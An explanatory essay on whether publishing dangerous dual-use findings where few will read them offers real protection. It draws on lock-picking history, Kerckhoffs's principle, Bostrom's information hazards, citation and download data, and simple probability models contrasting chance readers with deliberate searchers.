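# Obscurity as Protection for Dangerous Research: Does Low Readership Keep Sensitive Findings Safe?

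## What does it mean to rely on obscurity?

Security through obscurity means relying on others not noticing or knowing something, instead of on a defence that holds once they know it. The phrase comes from computer security, where people mostly use it as a criticism, but researchers can rely on obscurity too. Suppose a researcher has a result that could help someone do serious harm. The work had a good purpose, a few specialists would like to check it, and the researcher expects about forty people ever to open the report. The researcher would be relying on obscurity if they put the report online because they thought a dangerous person was unlikely to be among so few readers.

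Whether that is a good answer depends on what, exactly, keeps the result away from the person who would misuse it.

### Secret, obscure and hard to use

A result is secret if someone blocks access to it, for example by locking the report in a cabinet or keeping it on a server and checking who requests it. It is obscure if access is open but few people look. The report with forty readers is obscure in this sense, because anyone else who knows what to search for can get it in a minute. A result is hard to use if people who have read it still can't readily apply it because they lack equipment or practice. People call all three kinds of result "hidden" or "safe", so they end up using an argument about one kind to support a claim about another.

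A passage about Victorian locks illustrates two of the conditions, obscurity and difficulty. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two English locks that the public believed unpickable. According to Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* (1856), someone had explained the method in the Encyclopaedia Britannica nearly twenty years before, and "very few people did know, fortunately for our safes and strong boxes". The method was publicly available but obscure. The passage continues with the complaint that Hobbs had now taught it to every lock-picker in England who had "the requisite tools and fingers". Picking the locks was therefore still difficult after the method stopped being obscure.

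These protections also fail in different ways. A leak can end secrecy all at once. Difficulty protects less as tools get cheaper and skills spread. Obscurity fails one reader at a time, when someone looks for the report and finds it, and the author probably never hears about it.

Security writers have added a little to the confusion, because when they criticize "obscurity" they mostly mean secrecy, typically a manufacturer's refusal to say how a product works. Their arguments need some adapting before they apply to an openly available paper that hardly anyone reads.

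### Locks, ciphers and software

Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition as the representative of Day & Newell, an American lock firm. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, a history of the lock-picking contests, treats them largely as marketing for locks. Observers widely credited Hobbs with opening Chubb's "detector" lock within thirty minutes, though Chubb disputed that the test was fair. He took fifty-one hours, spread over sixteen days, to open the Bramah lock, which had stood for decades in a Piccadilly shop window beside an offer of two hundred guineas to anyone who could pick it. The Times worried that the taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong class of person, and some journalists left his methods out of their reports for the same reason.

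The best-known reply to that worry is that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more than any book could teach them. There is no record of Hobbs saying this in 1851. It appeared in Hobbs and Dodd, *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which George Dodd compiled, Charles Tomlinson edited and Hobbs corrected sheet by sheet, so the wording may not be his. The book compares exposing the flaws in locks to exposing how dealers adulterated London's milk. Timid people feared that the exposure would teach adulteration, but the milkmen already knew the methods and only the buyers learned anything.

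The argument that publishing a lock's weaknesses is harmless because thieves already know them is a good one if they really do. In 1853 the Wolverhampton Chronicle, Chubb's local paper and hardly neutral, reported that despite the publicity nobody had yet committed a robbery by picking a Chubb lock. Price looked for cases of thieves picking a good modern lock and found none. A decade later he went through thirty-six recent safe-breakings, and two involved lock-picking. According to Churchill, thieves copied the original keys, or hammered wedges into the safe and wrenched the door open. So publicity did little visible harm, but apparently because picking a lock took longer than using a crowbar, not because burglars had always known how to do it. Anyone who cites the lock controversy in favour of publishing is relying, perhaps without noticing, on the published method being hard to use.

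The makers did respond, though, by selling locks with guards and false notches meant to defeat Hobbs's technique.

The principle that security specialists cite most often comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who listed six requirements for an army's cipher system in *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883). The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant its material part (code tables, dictionaries, mechanical devices), not the key, which is the short, changeable item that the correspondents agree on. An army that gives such materials to many people may lose some of them in any battle, while the key should be something officers can remember and change at will. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*,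 gives the modern wording, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

The principle is narrower than its reputation. Kerckhoffs set aside the case of a few people exchanging letters for a short while, for whom, he thought, plenty of ingenious schemes would do. He was writing about a system that many people use for an unlimited time, and one with a part its users can replace. His advice amounts to keeping the secrecy where a loss is cheap to repair. (He also faced the author's question himself. The article contained a new way to break ciphers then in common use, and he wrote that he did not think himself a bad citizen for exposing a weakness that foreign enemies could exploit all too easily.)

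None of these people coined the phrase. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, took "some of the blame" for spreading it through talks in 1990 and a textbook in 1991, and in CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* he said it arguably goes back to Kerckhoffs. By 2002 it had become a general argument against hiding flaws. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hiding a vulnerability makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. They said that people in parts of the hacker world gain status by passing on security holes, so the information spreads quickly there, while defenders are left uninformed if professionals keep quiet. Their most extreme example was a way of breaking into computers through the domain name system, the internet's address book. Attackers knew of the problem long before most defenders did, and Bellovin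 and Bush thought this had probably delayed the cryptographic remedy. They still supported giving a manufacturer a short early warning before going public. They submitted the four-page text as a draft to the internet's engineering body, but it expired without becoming a standard.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) is the fullest current statement of security researchers' case against relying on obscurity. The paper concedes that keeping a design secret makes an attacker's job harder if engineers have also built in every good defence. But it argues that secrecy as the main protection is risky and breeds false confidence, and that decades of experience show closed designs tend to be weaker. It adds that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack somebody published, so suppressing the attack leaves the flaw for the next person to find.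 The norm it describes is to tell the maker first and the public after a delay, rather than to disclose everything immediately.

Spafford was less critical of obscurity. He pointed out that most systems in use have undiscovered flaws, which do no damage until an attacker finds them, so in that sense obscurity works. But he thought it hopeless to try to keep a known flaw quiet indefinitely against determined opponents. Ed Felten, in a comment under the same CERIAS piece, gave what may be the most useful reason to distrust obscurity, which is that we can calculate the odds that an adversary will guess a random key but not the odds that they will guess the design. The author's figure of forty has the same defect, because it estimates how many people will read the report, not the probability that one particular unwelcome person will.

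### A finding has no key and no patch

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm. *Great Expectations*, an article on the ethics of bird-flu research, extends the "dual-use dilemma" to materials and technologies and gives nuclear science as an older example. The most discussed case is a pair of papers on the H5N1 influenza virus submitted to Science and Nature. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the results might improve pandemic preparedness but might also raise the chance that someone releases a dangerous strain, by accident or on purpose. The journals eventually published modified versions.

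The cryptographer Bruce Schneier used that case to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to biology. In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research* (2012), he warned that secrecy is fragile and that "once secret data become public, there is no way to go back". He argued that leaving out the technical details helps little, because knowing that a result exists already gets a competent researcher much of the way to reproducing it. He also argued that technical difficulty only delays people, since a doctoral thesis of twenty years ago is a school science project today. Schneier was writing about secrecy and difficulty, and didn't discuss openly published papers that nobody reads. He had no reason to, since the two papers in question were headed for widely read journals.

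The security argument for publishing is partly that hidden information gets out, but mainly that openness gets flaws fixed, and this second point may not fully carry over to disease research. Microsoft's monthly update for September 2026 repaired roughly 972 vulnerabilities, a record, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026). Each of those flaws had an owner who could fix it and a channel for distributing the fix, but a finding about how a disease spreads has neither. Readers commenting on Schneier's essay objected that people can't be patched and that there is no vendor to tell in confidence. One replied that a vaccine is a sort of patch. Another pointed out that a software fix may take weeks, while getting from understanding a disease to having a vaccine can take years or decades. Schneier acknowledged that virology is not computer science, and hoped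 that vaccine developers might one day work in step with the researchers.

In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2023), a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, uses full disclosure to show how the two fields' habits differ. In computer security, it is good practice to explain in detail how you found a flaw, so that others can find similar ones, and to go public after perhaps ninety days whether or not the vendor has fixed it. He thought the same habit would be bad practice in biosecurity. Hall and colleagues are also cautious, seeing only limited parallels between their own field's debates and worries about deliberate misuse, and they mention biosecurity as a field where vulnerabilities are hard to fix.

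Authors cannot take back a finding once it is published. In an example from computer science, companies in the 2000s posted "anonymised" records of people's film viewing and web searches, and outsiders then showed how to match names to some of the records. Practice improved a good deal afterwards, but the data were already public, and Hall and colleagues remark that the publishing "could not be undone".

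If the damage from a finding can't be repaired, the weakness of obscurity is no longer a reason to publish. It may even be a reason to restrict access, and the author might do better that way than by leaving the work open but unread, though restrictions can fail too. One commenter under Schneier's essay drew a gloomier conclusion, that obscurity "might be weak, but it might also be all we've got". Findings vary in whether repair is possible. A reported software flaw is patchable by definition, and some biological results point directly to a countermeasure. Peter Swire has written a general model of when disclosure helps security. Quoting Kerckhoffs does not settle the matter in favour of openness, because his principle applies to the design of systems whose users can change the key.

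### Data, ideas and attention

What the forty-first reader could learn from a report also matters, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary for discussing it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition requires only a risk, so a paper on a worrying technology can carry an information hazard even if the technology later proves harmless, as Convergence Analysis stresses in *What are information hazards?* Three of the many types Bostrom lists are relevant to obscure research.

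A data hazard lies in specific details. Bostrom's example is a burglar who benefits from knowing the date and hour when a family will be home. An idea hazard lies in a general thought that a prepared person can develop without the details. For example, a good locksmith who hears that someone has picked a Bramah lock knows that the effort is worth making. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can be enough to create this kind of hazard. Removing the tables from a risky report may therefore leave most of the hazard in its abstract.

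An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing people to a dangerous possibility, even one already described in public. Suppose a family's travel dates are on a public web page that nobody visits. A friend who links to the page from a busy forum discloses nothing new but still makes a burglary more likely. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces an enormous search, and anyone who points out the promising ways shortens it. He calls it a mistake to suppose that once an idea is public, discussing it further can do no more harm.

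If that is right, the author with forty readers does have some protection, because attention can add risk only where the lack of it was holding some risk back. Obscurity may even protect better than secrecy in one respect. An adversary who discovers that someone is trying to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An unread report on an open server doesn't give adversaries that clue, but the advantage lasts only until somebody writes about the report, and the author can't control when that happens.

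## Why might work that few people read be safe to publish?

The case for publishing a report that only forty people will read rests mostly on probability. Very few people both want to do serious harm and could use the report to do it. Suppose one person in 100,000 fits that description, and that the readers are a more or less random sample of people. The chance that one of the forty is dangerous is then about 1 in 2,500, and few researchers would withhold useful work over a risk that small.

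Some AI alignment theorists have a fuller version of this argument. They study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which means working out what intelligence and goals are. Some of their findings could also help a company build a more powerful system before anyone knows how to control it, so they regularly have to decide how private to keep their work. Under what they call the "nobody cares" model, an obscure theorist needs to take almost no precautions, because outsiders will ignore the work anyway.

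### How an idea fails to spread

The model starts from the claim that most ideas reproduce at a rate below one, meaning that each reader passes the idea on to fewer than one new reader on average. Each round of new readers is then smaller than the last, as in an epidemic that is dying out. If forty people find the report on their own and every two readers bring in one more, the forty bring in twenty, who bring in ten, and the total approaches eighty. In general, n initial readers and a rate r below one lead to n/(1 − r) readers in total. At a rate of 0.9 the forty become 400, and at 0.95 they become 800. Obscurity therefore protects an idea much less when its rate is close to one.

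The rate would be so low because most theoretical ideas, including ones that sound good to intelligent people, achieve little when somebody tries them. The good ones usually need months of work, further insights and parts that nobody has built yet. Practitioners know this, so they ignore theory until they see it work, usually in an impressive demonstration. They make an exception for people with high standing or a record of interesting results, whose untested ideas they will read.

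Theoretical ideas are hard to put into practice, which slows down anyone who tries to apply them and also keeps most people from reading about them. Their obscurity therefore comes partly from their difficulty. Difficulty and obscurity may give strong protection together, but both could weaken at once, because practitioners would have less reason to ignore theory if it became easy to try out.

One proponent guesses, without any measurements, that publishing 95% of the insights behind an advance would shorten the average time until an outsider builds it by perhaps 10%, and publishing all of them by perhaps 20%, provided nobody demonstrates the advance. The proponent compares this to a software library. Programmers won't use one that is only 95% finished, and few will find a finished one that nobody has demonstrated.

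The model also implies that discussing an already public idea is usually fine, since an idea that hasn't become popular probably doesn't spread well. Bostrom's attention hazard suggests otherwise, because it doesn't depend on the idea becoming popular.

### When does the argument hold?

Proponents consider a theorist's little-read work safe to publish only if the theorist releases no impressive demonstrations, isn't well known outside alignment research, and isn't working on anything that would immediately or directly make AI much more capable.

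The first two conditions also restrict what the author does later. An author who relies on being ignored has to remain uninteresting until the earlier work is clearly harmless, because a success sends people back to the old papers. Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues (2011), in *How Citation Boosts Promote Scientific Paradigm Shifts and Nobel Prizes*, analysed several million citations and found that the landmark papers of Nobel laureates and other famous scientists raised the citation rates of their previous publications. A theorist who later succeeds may therefore have to keep the success secret so that few people read the early work. Proponents expect this to be rare because most early theory turns out not to matter for building AI.

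They also admit that once the wrong person notices the work, the model offers no protection beyond the difficulty of applying it. For results that directly advance AI capabilities, they recommend a stricter model, in which the author doesn't publish and may tell nobody at all, though often only for long enough to test whether the result matters. Even a handful of people trying out such a result is too many, because one of them might see a large gain and rush to produce a demonstration. They reason that spies are not a great concern because an intelligence agency wouldn't publish what it stole.

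The strictest model assumes an active adversary and requires protection against deliberate theft. It applies when someone is likely to look for the result and would gain a great deal from it with little further work. Proponents hope such cases are rare.

It is hard to know in time which model applies. Theory accumulates in small pieces, almost all of which look harmless when they are posted. By the time a researcher sees that the pieces add up to something dangerous, most of them may already be public, and a stranger could supply the last one without realising what it completes. The reply to this objection is the guess above that publishing 95% of the insights speeds outsiders up only a little.

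But proponents concede that a theory that turns out to be useful for making AI safe is also unusually likely to be useful for building AI, which seems more damaging to their case. Most alignment theory may well be irrelevant to AI companies, but the part that works is less likely to be.

### The obscure journal

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish make a similar suggestion about biosecurity in *Bioinfohazards*. They write that, for some ideas, an author can get almost all the benefit of sharing by telling one key researcher or publishing in the journal of an obscure subfield, while avoiding most of the risk that the idea reaches "a foolish or bad actor". They make this suggestion in a single sentence and don't develop it.

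One of their own examples shows how much a single informed listener can do, even when nothing has been published. In 1972 a graduate student mentioned to other students that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A worried scientist then told her supervisor that the virus causes tumours in small animals. According to Crawford and colleagues, the laboratory had not fully thought through the danger until then.

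An obscure journal probably works better against "foolish" people than "bad" ones. Crawford and colleagues describe careless actors as people who might never have a certain idea themselves but would act on it if they heard it. Such people typically come across a finding without looking for it, and few people come across anything in an obscure journal. But obscurity also makes it harder to reach careless people whom the author would like to warn. In an example from the post, an academic finds that a strain of bacteria often escapes from laboratories and decides not to publish, and other laboratories then start work on it with lax containment. A warning in a journal that those laboratories don't read would hardly have helped them.

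A paper in an obscure journal can also become more dangerous over time, because it stays available while the technology around it improves. Crawford and colleagues point out that putting the smallpox genome online was not particularly dangerous at the time, but that DNA synthesis later became cheap and easy.

### How many readers does a little-read paper have?

Under the "nobody cares" model, the median paper gets about zero citations, excluding self-citations. That is too low for most indexed research. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) reports that, among articles in the Web of Science, a large journal database, the share still uncited after ten years fell from 34% in 1980 to 11% in 2010, again excluding self-citations.

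The share of uncited papers varies widely by field and by what one counts. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that only 1.5% of the computer systems papers in its sample were uncited after five years, and it quotes an earlier estimate of 44.8% for computer science as a whole. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, may better represent ordinary papers in unglamorous venues. About 12% of the papers at least three years old had no citations. The median paper from 2020 had four, so an author who expected little attention would usually have been right, but one paper from that year had 1,008, which raised the mean to 17.9.

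None of these figures covers forum posts and informal notes, where much alignment theory appears. The median there could well be zero, which would support the model.

A stronger popular claim is that half of all papers are read only by their authors, referees and editors. It comes from the opening paragraph of a 2007 magazine article by Lokman Meho, an expert on citations, which also included the claim that 90% of papers are never cited. When Remler (2014), a professor of public affairs, asked Meho for the evidence, he said that the magazine's editor had written the paragraph and, as far as he could recall, had got the figures from a speaker at a lecture.

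The correction did not spread well. Harzing (2025), in *Myth busted*, checked fifteen publications that referred to Remler's piece. Only four reported its finding correctly, and four others cited it in support of the myth. Harzing thinks academics kept repeating the claim partly because it made them feel good about their own work. Evidently an idea can spread without a demonstration, or even any evidence, if it is short and people enjoy repeating it.

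Download records show that uncited papers have readers, or at least visitors. *On full text download and citation distributions in scientific-scholarly journals* (Moed and Halevi, 2015) followed articles in 62 Elsevier journals for 45 months. Every article had at least one full-text download, while 10% had no citation. There were about a hundred downloads for each citation. Downloads were also more evenly spread than citations. In one mathematics journal, the most-cited half of the articles received 93% of the citations, while the most-downloaded half received 64% of the downloads. About nine in ten articles still had a download in the 45th month. Moed and Halevi chose the journals to cover many disciplines, not at random, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

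Papers that haven't been through a journal also attract visitors. *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints* covers a server where biologists post work before peer review, and reports a median of 279 downloads per paper up to late 2018. For microbiology, *Preprinting Microbiology* reports medians of 301 for the full text and 922 for the abstract, and the abstract figure matters more for an idea hazard.

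McGillivray and Astell (2019), in *The relationship between usage and citations in an open access mega journal*, found that articles in Scientific Reports had a median of 1,686 views and downloads in the first year, with a range of 207 to 99,365. They left out articles without citations, so the true minimum may be lower.

Download counts overstate reading to some extent. Mohammadi and Thelwall (2019) note in *Readership data and Research Impact* that web crawlers account for some downloads and that people save articles they never open. They add that nobody can know exactly how many readers a paper has, because copies circulate by email and on paper.

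Still, an author who expects forty readers for a preprint or journal article is probably underestimating. Under the same assumption that one person in a hundred thousand is dangerous, the risk would be about 1 in 330 with 300 readers and about 1 in 60 with 1,686. A risk of 1 in 330 might still be acceptable for a useful result whose misuse would do limited damage. For a result that could start an epidemic, even the 1 in 2,500 risk from forty readers looks high.

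### Readers who leave no trace

Citations also miss readers who don't write papers. Mohammadi and Thelwall call people who use research without citing it, such as students and practising professionals, "pure readers". In one survey they mention, 73% of non-publishing Canadian physicians read journal articles.

Practical material seems especially likely to go uncited. Harzing observes that laboratories download and follow each other's protocols without citing them. More than 11,000 articles mention her citation software, but just over 2,000 list it as a reference, even though she asks users to cite it.

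Downloads from Sci-Hub, a website that distributes papers without publishers' permission, suggest that many such readers work in industry. *Looking into Pandora's Box* found that 12 of the 20 most downloaded journals were in chemistry, and that publishers focused on chemistry and engineering were overrepresented. In the United States, at least half of people with doctorates in these fields join private companies, where access to journals may be poorer. The study does not establish whether that explains the pattern.

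Someone who planned to misuse a finding would be unlikely to publish anything about it, so a low citation count is very weak evidence that they haven't seen it. The download count would include their visit, but as one anonymous visit among several hundred.

### Can work that nobody notices do any good?

Some alignment researchers think the "nobody cares" model is self-defeating because work that nobody cares about can't help anyone. The developers of advanced AI can't use a safety technique they haven't heard of, and other theorists can't complete a theory they don't know about. The field also needs talented newcomers, and many of them want recognition, which is scarce in a field that depends on being ignored.

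The model's defenders reply that work can reach the right people without being popular, because those people know what to look for. Someone who has thought hard about how to control a powerful AI system will run into certain questions, search for work on them and find the few papers that exist. An engineer who only wants a better product is much less likely to ask those questions. The defenders accept that some later research will need a large community, but they think only its practical tools would have to be widely known, while the theory behind them could stay obscure.

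This answers the objection for the handful of specialists who would have searched for the research anyway. It is a weaker answer for a company that would use alignment research if it were famous but go ahead without it if it were obscure, and such a company is surely one of the readers a safety researcher most wants to reach.

If people who know what they need can find unpopular work, so can people who need it for a bad purpose. Whatever readers' intentions, obscurity holds back those who would only come across the work by chance, but it does little to stop searchers, meaning people who already know what kind of result they need and look for it.

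The model could still hold if friendly and hostile searchers asked different questions, and sometimes they may. Somebody who wants to sell a more capable system might never wonder how its goals could drift. But alignment theory is risky in the first place because it can answer questions that builders of AI also have. Critics of the model worry in particular about a few AI pioneers who search obscure literature for such insights. An AI system that takes in everything online would take in the research without having to search for it.

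The obscure journal has the same weakness, since it is obscure only to people outside its subfield. A weapons programme that hired a specialist from that subfield would have someone who already reads it.

The odds at the start of this section don't apply to someone searching for this kind of result, because searchers are not a random sample of the population. If a hostile searcher exists, the risk depends on findability, the probability that a competent search would turn up the document. That probability could be close to one even for a report that only forty people ever open.

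## What changes when the readers are experts looking for a particular result?

One critic of the "nobody cares" model accepts most of it, agreeing that ordinary practitioners follow whatever is popular or immediately useful. The critic worries instead about a few pioneers who start work on the next big idea in AI long before it arrives. Such people recognise an important insight when they see one, and they look for insights where their colleagues don't.

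The critic compares these readers to someone trying to build the fastest man-made object. The record-holder is a train, a competitor is building a better train, and the newspapers follow the contest. A pioneer has thought of the first rocket but can't finish the prototype without better heat-resistant tiles. The pioneer has no reason to follow the train news and will search the obscure literature on tiles instead.

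A proponent of the model considered several replies and found none good enough. A pioneer might never come across the work, but so little technical writing existed on the proponent's subject that anyone looking for some could plausibly find it. The people who found it might already care about making AI safe, or come to care after reading it, but some wouldn't. The critic added that readers can take an author's insight and ignore the author's warnings, as the critic does with several well-known writers. The lack of a demonstration wouldn't help much either, since a pioneer could probably recognise a useful theory after a few days' attention. The proponent concluded that obscurity protects less against pioneers than against most people, because pioneers know what to look for and don't need an idea to become popular before it reaches them.

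The first of these replies fails for a reason that applies well beyond AI. A neglected subject attracts few readers, but it also has few papers, so someone looking for a particular result can find it more easily.

The concession is limited, though. The pioneers are hypothetical, and the proponent didn't say how much weaker the protection is. The critic's preferred policy would also be very hard to follow. An author would have to work out the whole path to advanced AI, tell nobody, and publish no result that was part of it, however far that result was from practical use. The critic admits that working out the path is the difficult step.

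### Searchers and chance readers

How much weaker the protection is depends on three probabilities. For one hostile group in one year,

risk = P(searches) × P(finds it, given a search) × P(can use it, given a find).

The middle term in the formula is findability. The formula doesn't include the number of readers, because a group that searches competently can find a paper that no one else reads.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three groups might want the result and each has a 0.2 chance of searching for it each year. A search finds a famous paper with probability 0.95 and an obscure one with probability 0.5, so each group has a 0.19 chance per year of finding the famous paper and a 0.1 chance of finding the obscure one. The chance that at least one group succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.81³, or 47%, for the famous paper and 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, for the obscure one. Over ten years the exponent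 rises from 3 to 30, and the chances rise to 99.8% and 96%.

| Findability | At least one group finds it within a year | Within ten years | Average wait for the first find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (famous) | 47% | 99.8% | 2.1 years |
| 0.5 (obscure) | 27% | 96% | 3.7 years |
| 0.01 (almost unfindable) | 0.6% | 6% | 167 years |

Making the paper obscure nearly halves the risk in the first year but hardly changes it over ten years. The author mostly gains a delay of about a year and a half. To keep the ten-year risk below 10%, the paper would have to be so obscure that only about one competent search in 57 found it.

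These figures cover only the chance that someone finds the paper. If only one find in ten led to the paper being used, the ten-year risk would fall from 96% to 26% for the obscure paper and would be 44% for the famous one, so obscurity would matter more.

The risk from chance readers, who come across a finding without looking for it, rises and falls with readership, as in the earlier estimates. If one in a million of them would misuse the result, cutting readership from 50,000 to 50 lowers the expected number of misuses from 0.05 to 0.00005.

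So readership is a good measure of the risk from chance readers, but the risk from searchers depends on how easy the paper is to find. Readership and findability often rise together, because fame makes a paper easier to find, but a paper with only fifty readers can still have a title that names its result exactly. *The Case for Online Obscurity*, a legal article on privacy, cites an estimate that 80–99% of the web is hidden from general-purpose search engines and accessible only to people with the right search terms, the address or insider knowledge. An expert in the subject is likely to have the right search terms and may have the insider knowledge too.

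### What if one search resembles the next?

The ten-year figures treat every search as independent of the others, which is probably wrong.

Different searches may miss the obscure paper for the same reason. If it uses unusual terms for its subject, a group that misses it this year will probably miss it next year, and the other two groups will probably miss it too. In the extreme case, either every search finds the paper or none does, with a 0.5 chance of each. Some group will almost certainly search within ten years, so the ten-year risk is about 50%, compared with 95% for the famous paper. Obscurity would then keep protecting the paper as long as people searched in the same ways.

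Motives may persist as well. A 0.2 chance of searching each year could mean that every group searches occasionally. It could also mean that each group has a 0.2 chance of running a programme that needs the result, and that groups with a programme search every year while the rest never do. If each yearly search then has an independent chance of success, the ten-year risk is 49% for the famous and the obscure paper alike, because a group with a programme will almost certainly succeed within ten attempts.

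So the independence assumption can make obscurity seem less or more protective than it is, depending on what persists. The second pattern seems more realistic for a weapons programme or a company with a long-term plan. A group willing to keep searching can also vary its search terms and hire people from other fields, which makes it less likely to repeat its failures.

People who are good at finding a technical paper are often good at using it, so multiplying the average chances of finding and using it can understate the risk. Imagine that half of the searchers are experts, with a 0.9 chance of finding the paper and a 0.9 chance of being able to use it, and that the other half are novices, for whom both chances are 0.1. Both chances average 0.5 across all searchers, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. The true chance that a search ends in a usable find is 0.41, because nearly everyone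 who finds the paper is an expert, and obscurity mostly stops people who couldn't have used the result.

### Can a searcher keep trying?

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, studied a similar problem with hidden defences. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he asked why computer experts say there is no security in obscurity while armies hide so much. He proposed that the value of hiding something depends on whether attackers are on their first attempt or one of many, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can share that with other attackers.

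Swire's usual example is a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser, but one who gets past it won't fall for it next time, and one who can radio their friends will save them from it too. Swire reduces the three factors to how closely each attack resembles a first attack.

Hidden traps protect software less than they protect a fort. Suppose there are twelve ways to break into a program, and the designer has set traps on eleven of them that make it freeze for good. Those odds would deter someone attacking a fort, but a hacker can open another copy of the program. Aitel (2004), arguing with Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list, thought a single copy would be enough, because anyone can run a program as many times as they need. Swire replied that attackers can't always do this, for instance when the program runs on somebody else's system.

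An openly available paper is closer to the case Aitel had in mind. Searching takes almost no effort, and a failed search does the searcher no harm and may suggest better search terms. Obscurity is therefore a weak defence against a searcher by Swire's first two factors. Swire advises defenders to keep changing what they hide, for example by moving the pits between attacks, so that each attack is a first attack again, but researchers can't do this with a published paper.

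A hacker can tell when they have got through a firewall, but a searcher who finds nothing doesn't know whether they used the wrong words or the paper doesn't exist. Many searchers will then give up, though a group whose project is held up by one missing piece will presumably keep looking for longer.

The third factor, communication, is harder to judge. Swire observes that the internet lets attackers share a discovery instantly, but that they may not want to. People tell others when they hope for recognition, but not when they profit from keeping the secret. A state weapons programme that found a useful paper would probably stay quiet, so other attackers might not learn of it, although for the gravest kinds of misuse one find may be enough.

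Swire argued that a country at war should assume its enemy knows every flaw it has found in its own defences, because there is "no security in obscurity" against a determined and competent foe. That supports the critic of the "nobody cares" model. But Swire also thought that many systems never face such a foe. The network security experts he interviewed told him that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and are stuck if a step fails. Against them he saw a "practical, albeit limited, benefit" in obscurity. His evidence came only from interviews, and he called for proper research into how fast such knowledge spreads.

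The model gives a direction but no quantities. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post about a later draft, calls it "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranks the factors only as high or low. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, another response to the later version, defends the cryptographers' preference for secret keys but accepts that armies sometimes have to hide things. An army can't encrypt a troopship, so the ship's safety depends on keeping its route secret. But the route has to stay secret only until the ship arrives, while a dangerous paper has to stay unfound for as long as its result could do harm.

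### Who would have got the result anyway?

Finding a paper matters most when it gives a group something it would otherwise have lacked. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call it counterfactual possession when a would-be attacker gets the knowledge even without the publication. They were writing about a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating AI model that OpenAI released in stages from 2019 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile.

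Shevlane and Dafoe write that an attacker might get the knowledge anyway by discovering it independently, learning it from another attacker, or reading it when a different researcher publishes it. They think authors should leave the last possibility out of their decision and instead ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

Obscurity offers weaker protection when an expert needs to find only one of several useful papers. Suppose twenty researchers each post a paper that would serve an attacker's purpose, and each is reassured that a search has only a 5% chance of finding their own. If those chances are independent, a single search has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the papers.

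An attacker who obtains a publication must also be able to understand and apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers will read and understand the research, how much they would need beyond the paper, and whether they could use defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detection system, to improve an attack. Of these factors, obscurity affects only whether attackers read the research. Experts looking for a particular result read the literature and understand it, so the author has to hope that the paper leaves out something they can't supply themselves.

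Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply a result but couldn't discover it themselves. Weaker attackers can't use the paper, and stronger ones don't need it. The size of the zone depends on the kind of knowledge. In their "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so the zone includes nearly everyone who could apply it. In their "script kiddie" case, applying the knowledge takes very little skill, so the zone extends down to people with almost none.

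The objection about pioneers is limited because the most capable searchers are also the most likely to work out the result themselves, which the simple risk formula does not account for. The formula can be corrected by multiplying the risk by the chance that the group would not have obtained the result another way. If a brilliant group had an 80% chance of finding the result without the paper, the paper would be responsible for only a fifth of the risk that the formula assigns to it, though it could still save the group time.

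But capability varies by field. Even the best rocket engineer alive may know nothing about ceramics. For a result about heat-resistant tiles, that engineer is in the middle of the Goldilocks zone, able to use the tiles but not to invent them. Experts search outside their own specialities because they can't produce everything they need. Shevlane and Dafoe make a related point about AI, that many groups could rebuild a model from a research paper, but very few outside the research community might have had the original insight.

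They also warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers. States may be the hardest to affect, but publication could make more difference to the many other groups with less talent and computing power. A single publication can help several kinds of reader, because its parts are useful to people with different skills and resources. Scientific insight helps people who were almost able to reach it themselves. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

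Obscurity is therefore more useful for some kinds of research than others. It may help protect code that a beginner could run, since beginners are poor at searching, at least until a better searcher finds the code and shares it. Alignment theorists mostly publish insights, and obscurity does much less to protect a deep insight, because the people who could use it are the ones most likely to find it.

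### Do defenders find it too?

Publishing a dangerous result can also help people who are trying to prevent the harm. The published version of Swire's model gives this help equal weight with the help to attackers. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model as sorting disclosures by how much they help each side. Advocates of open-source software assume that disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while armies assume the reverse. Swire uses the term "information sharing" for cases where disclosure helps both sides a good deal, and "public domain" for cases where it helps neither much.

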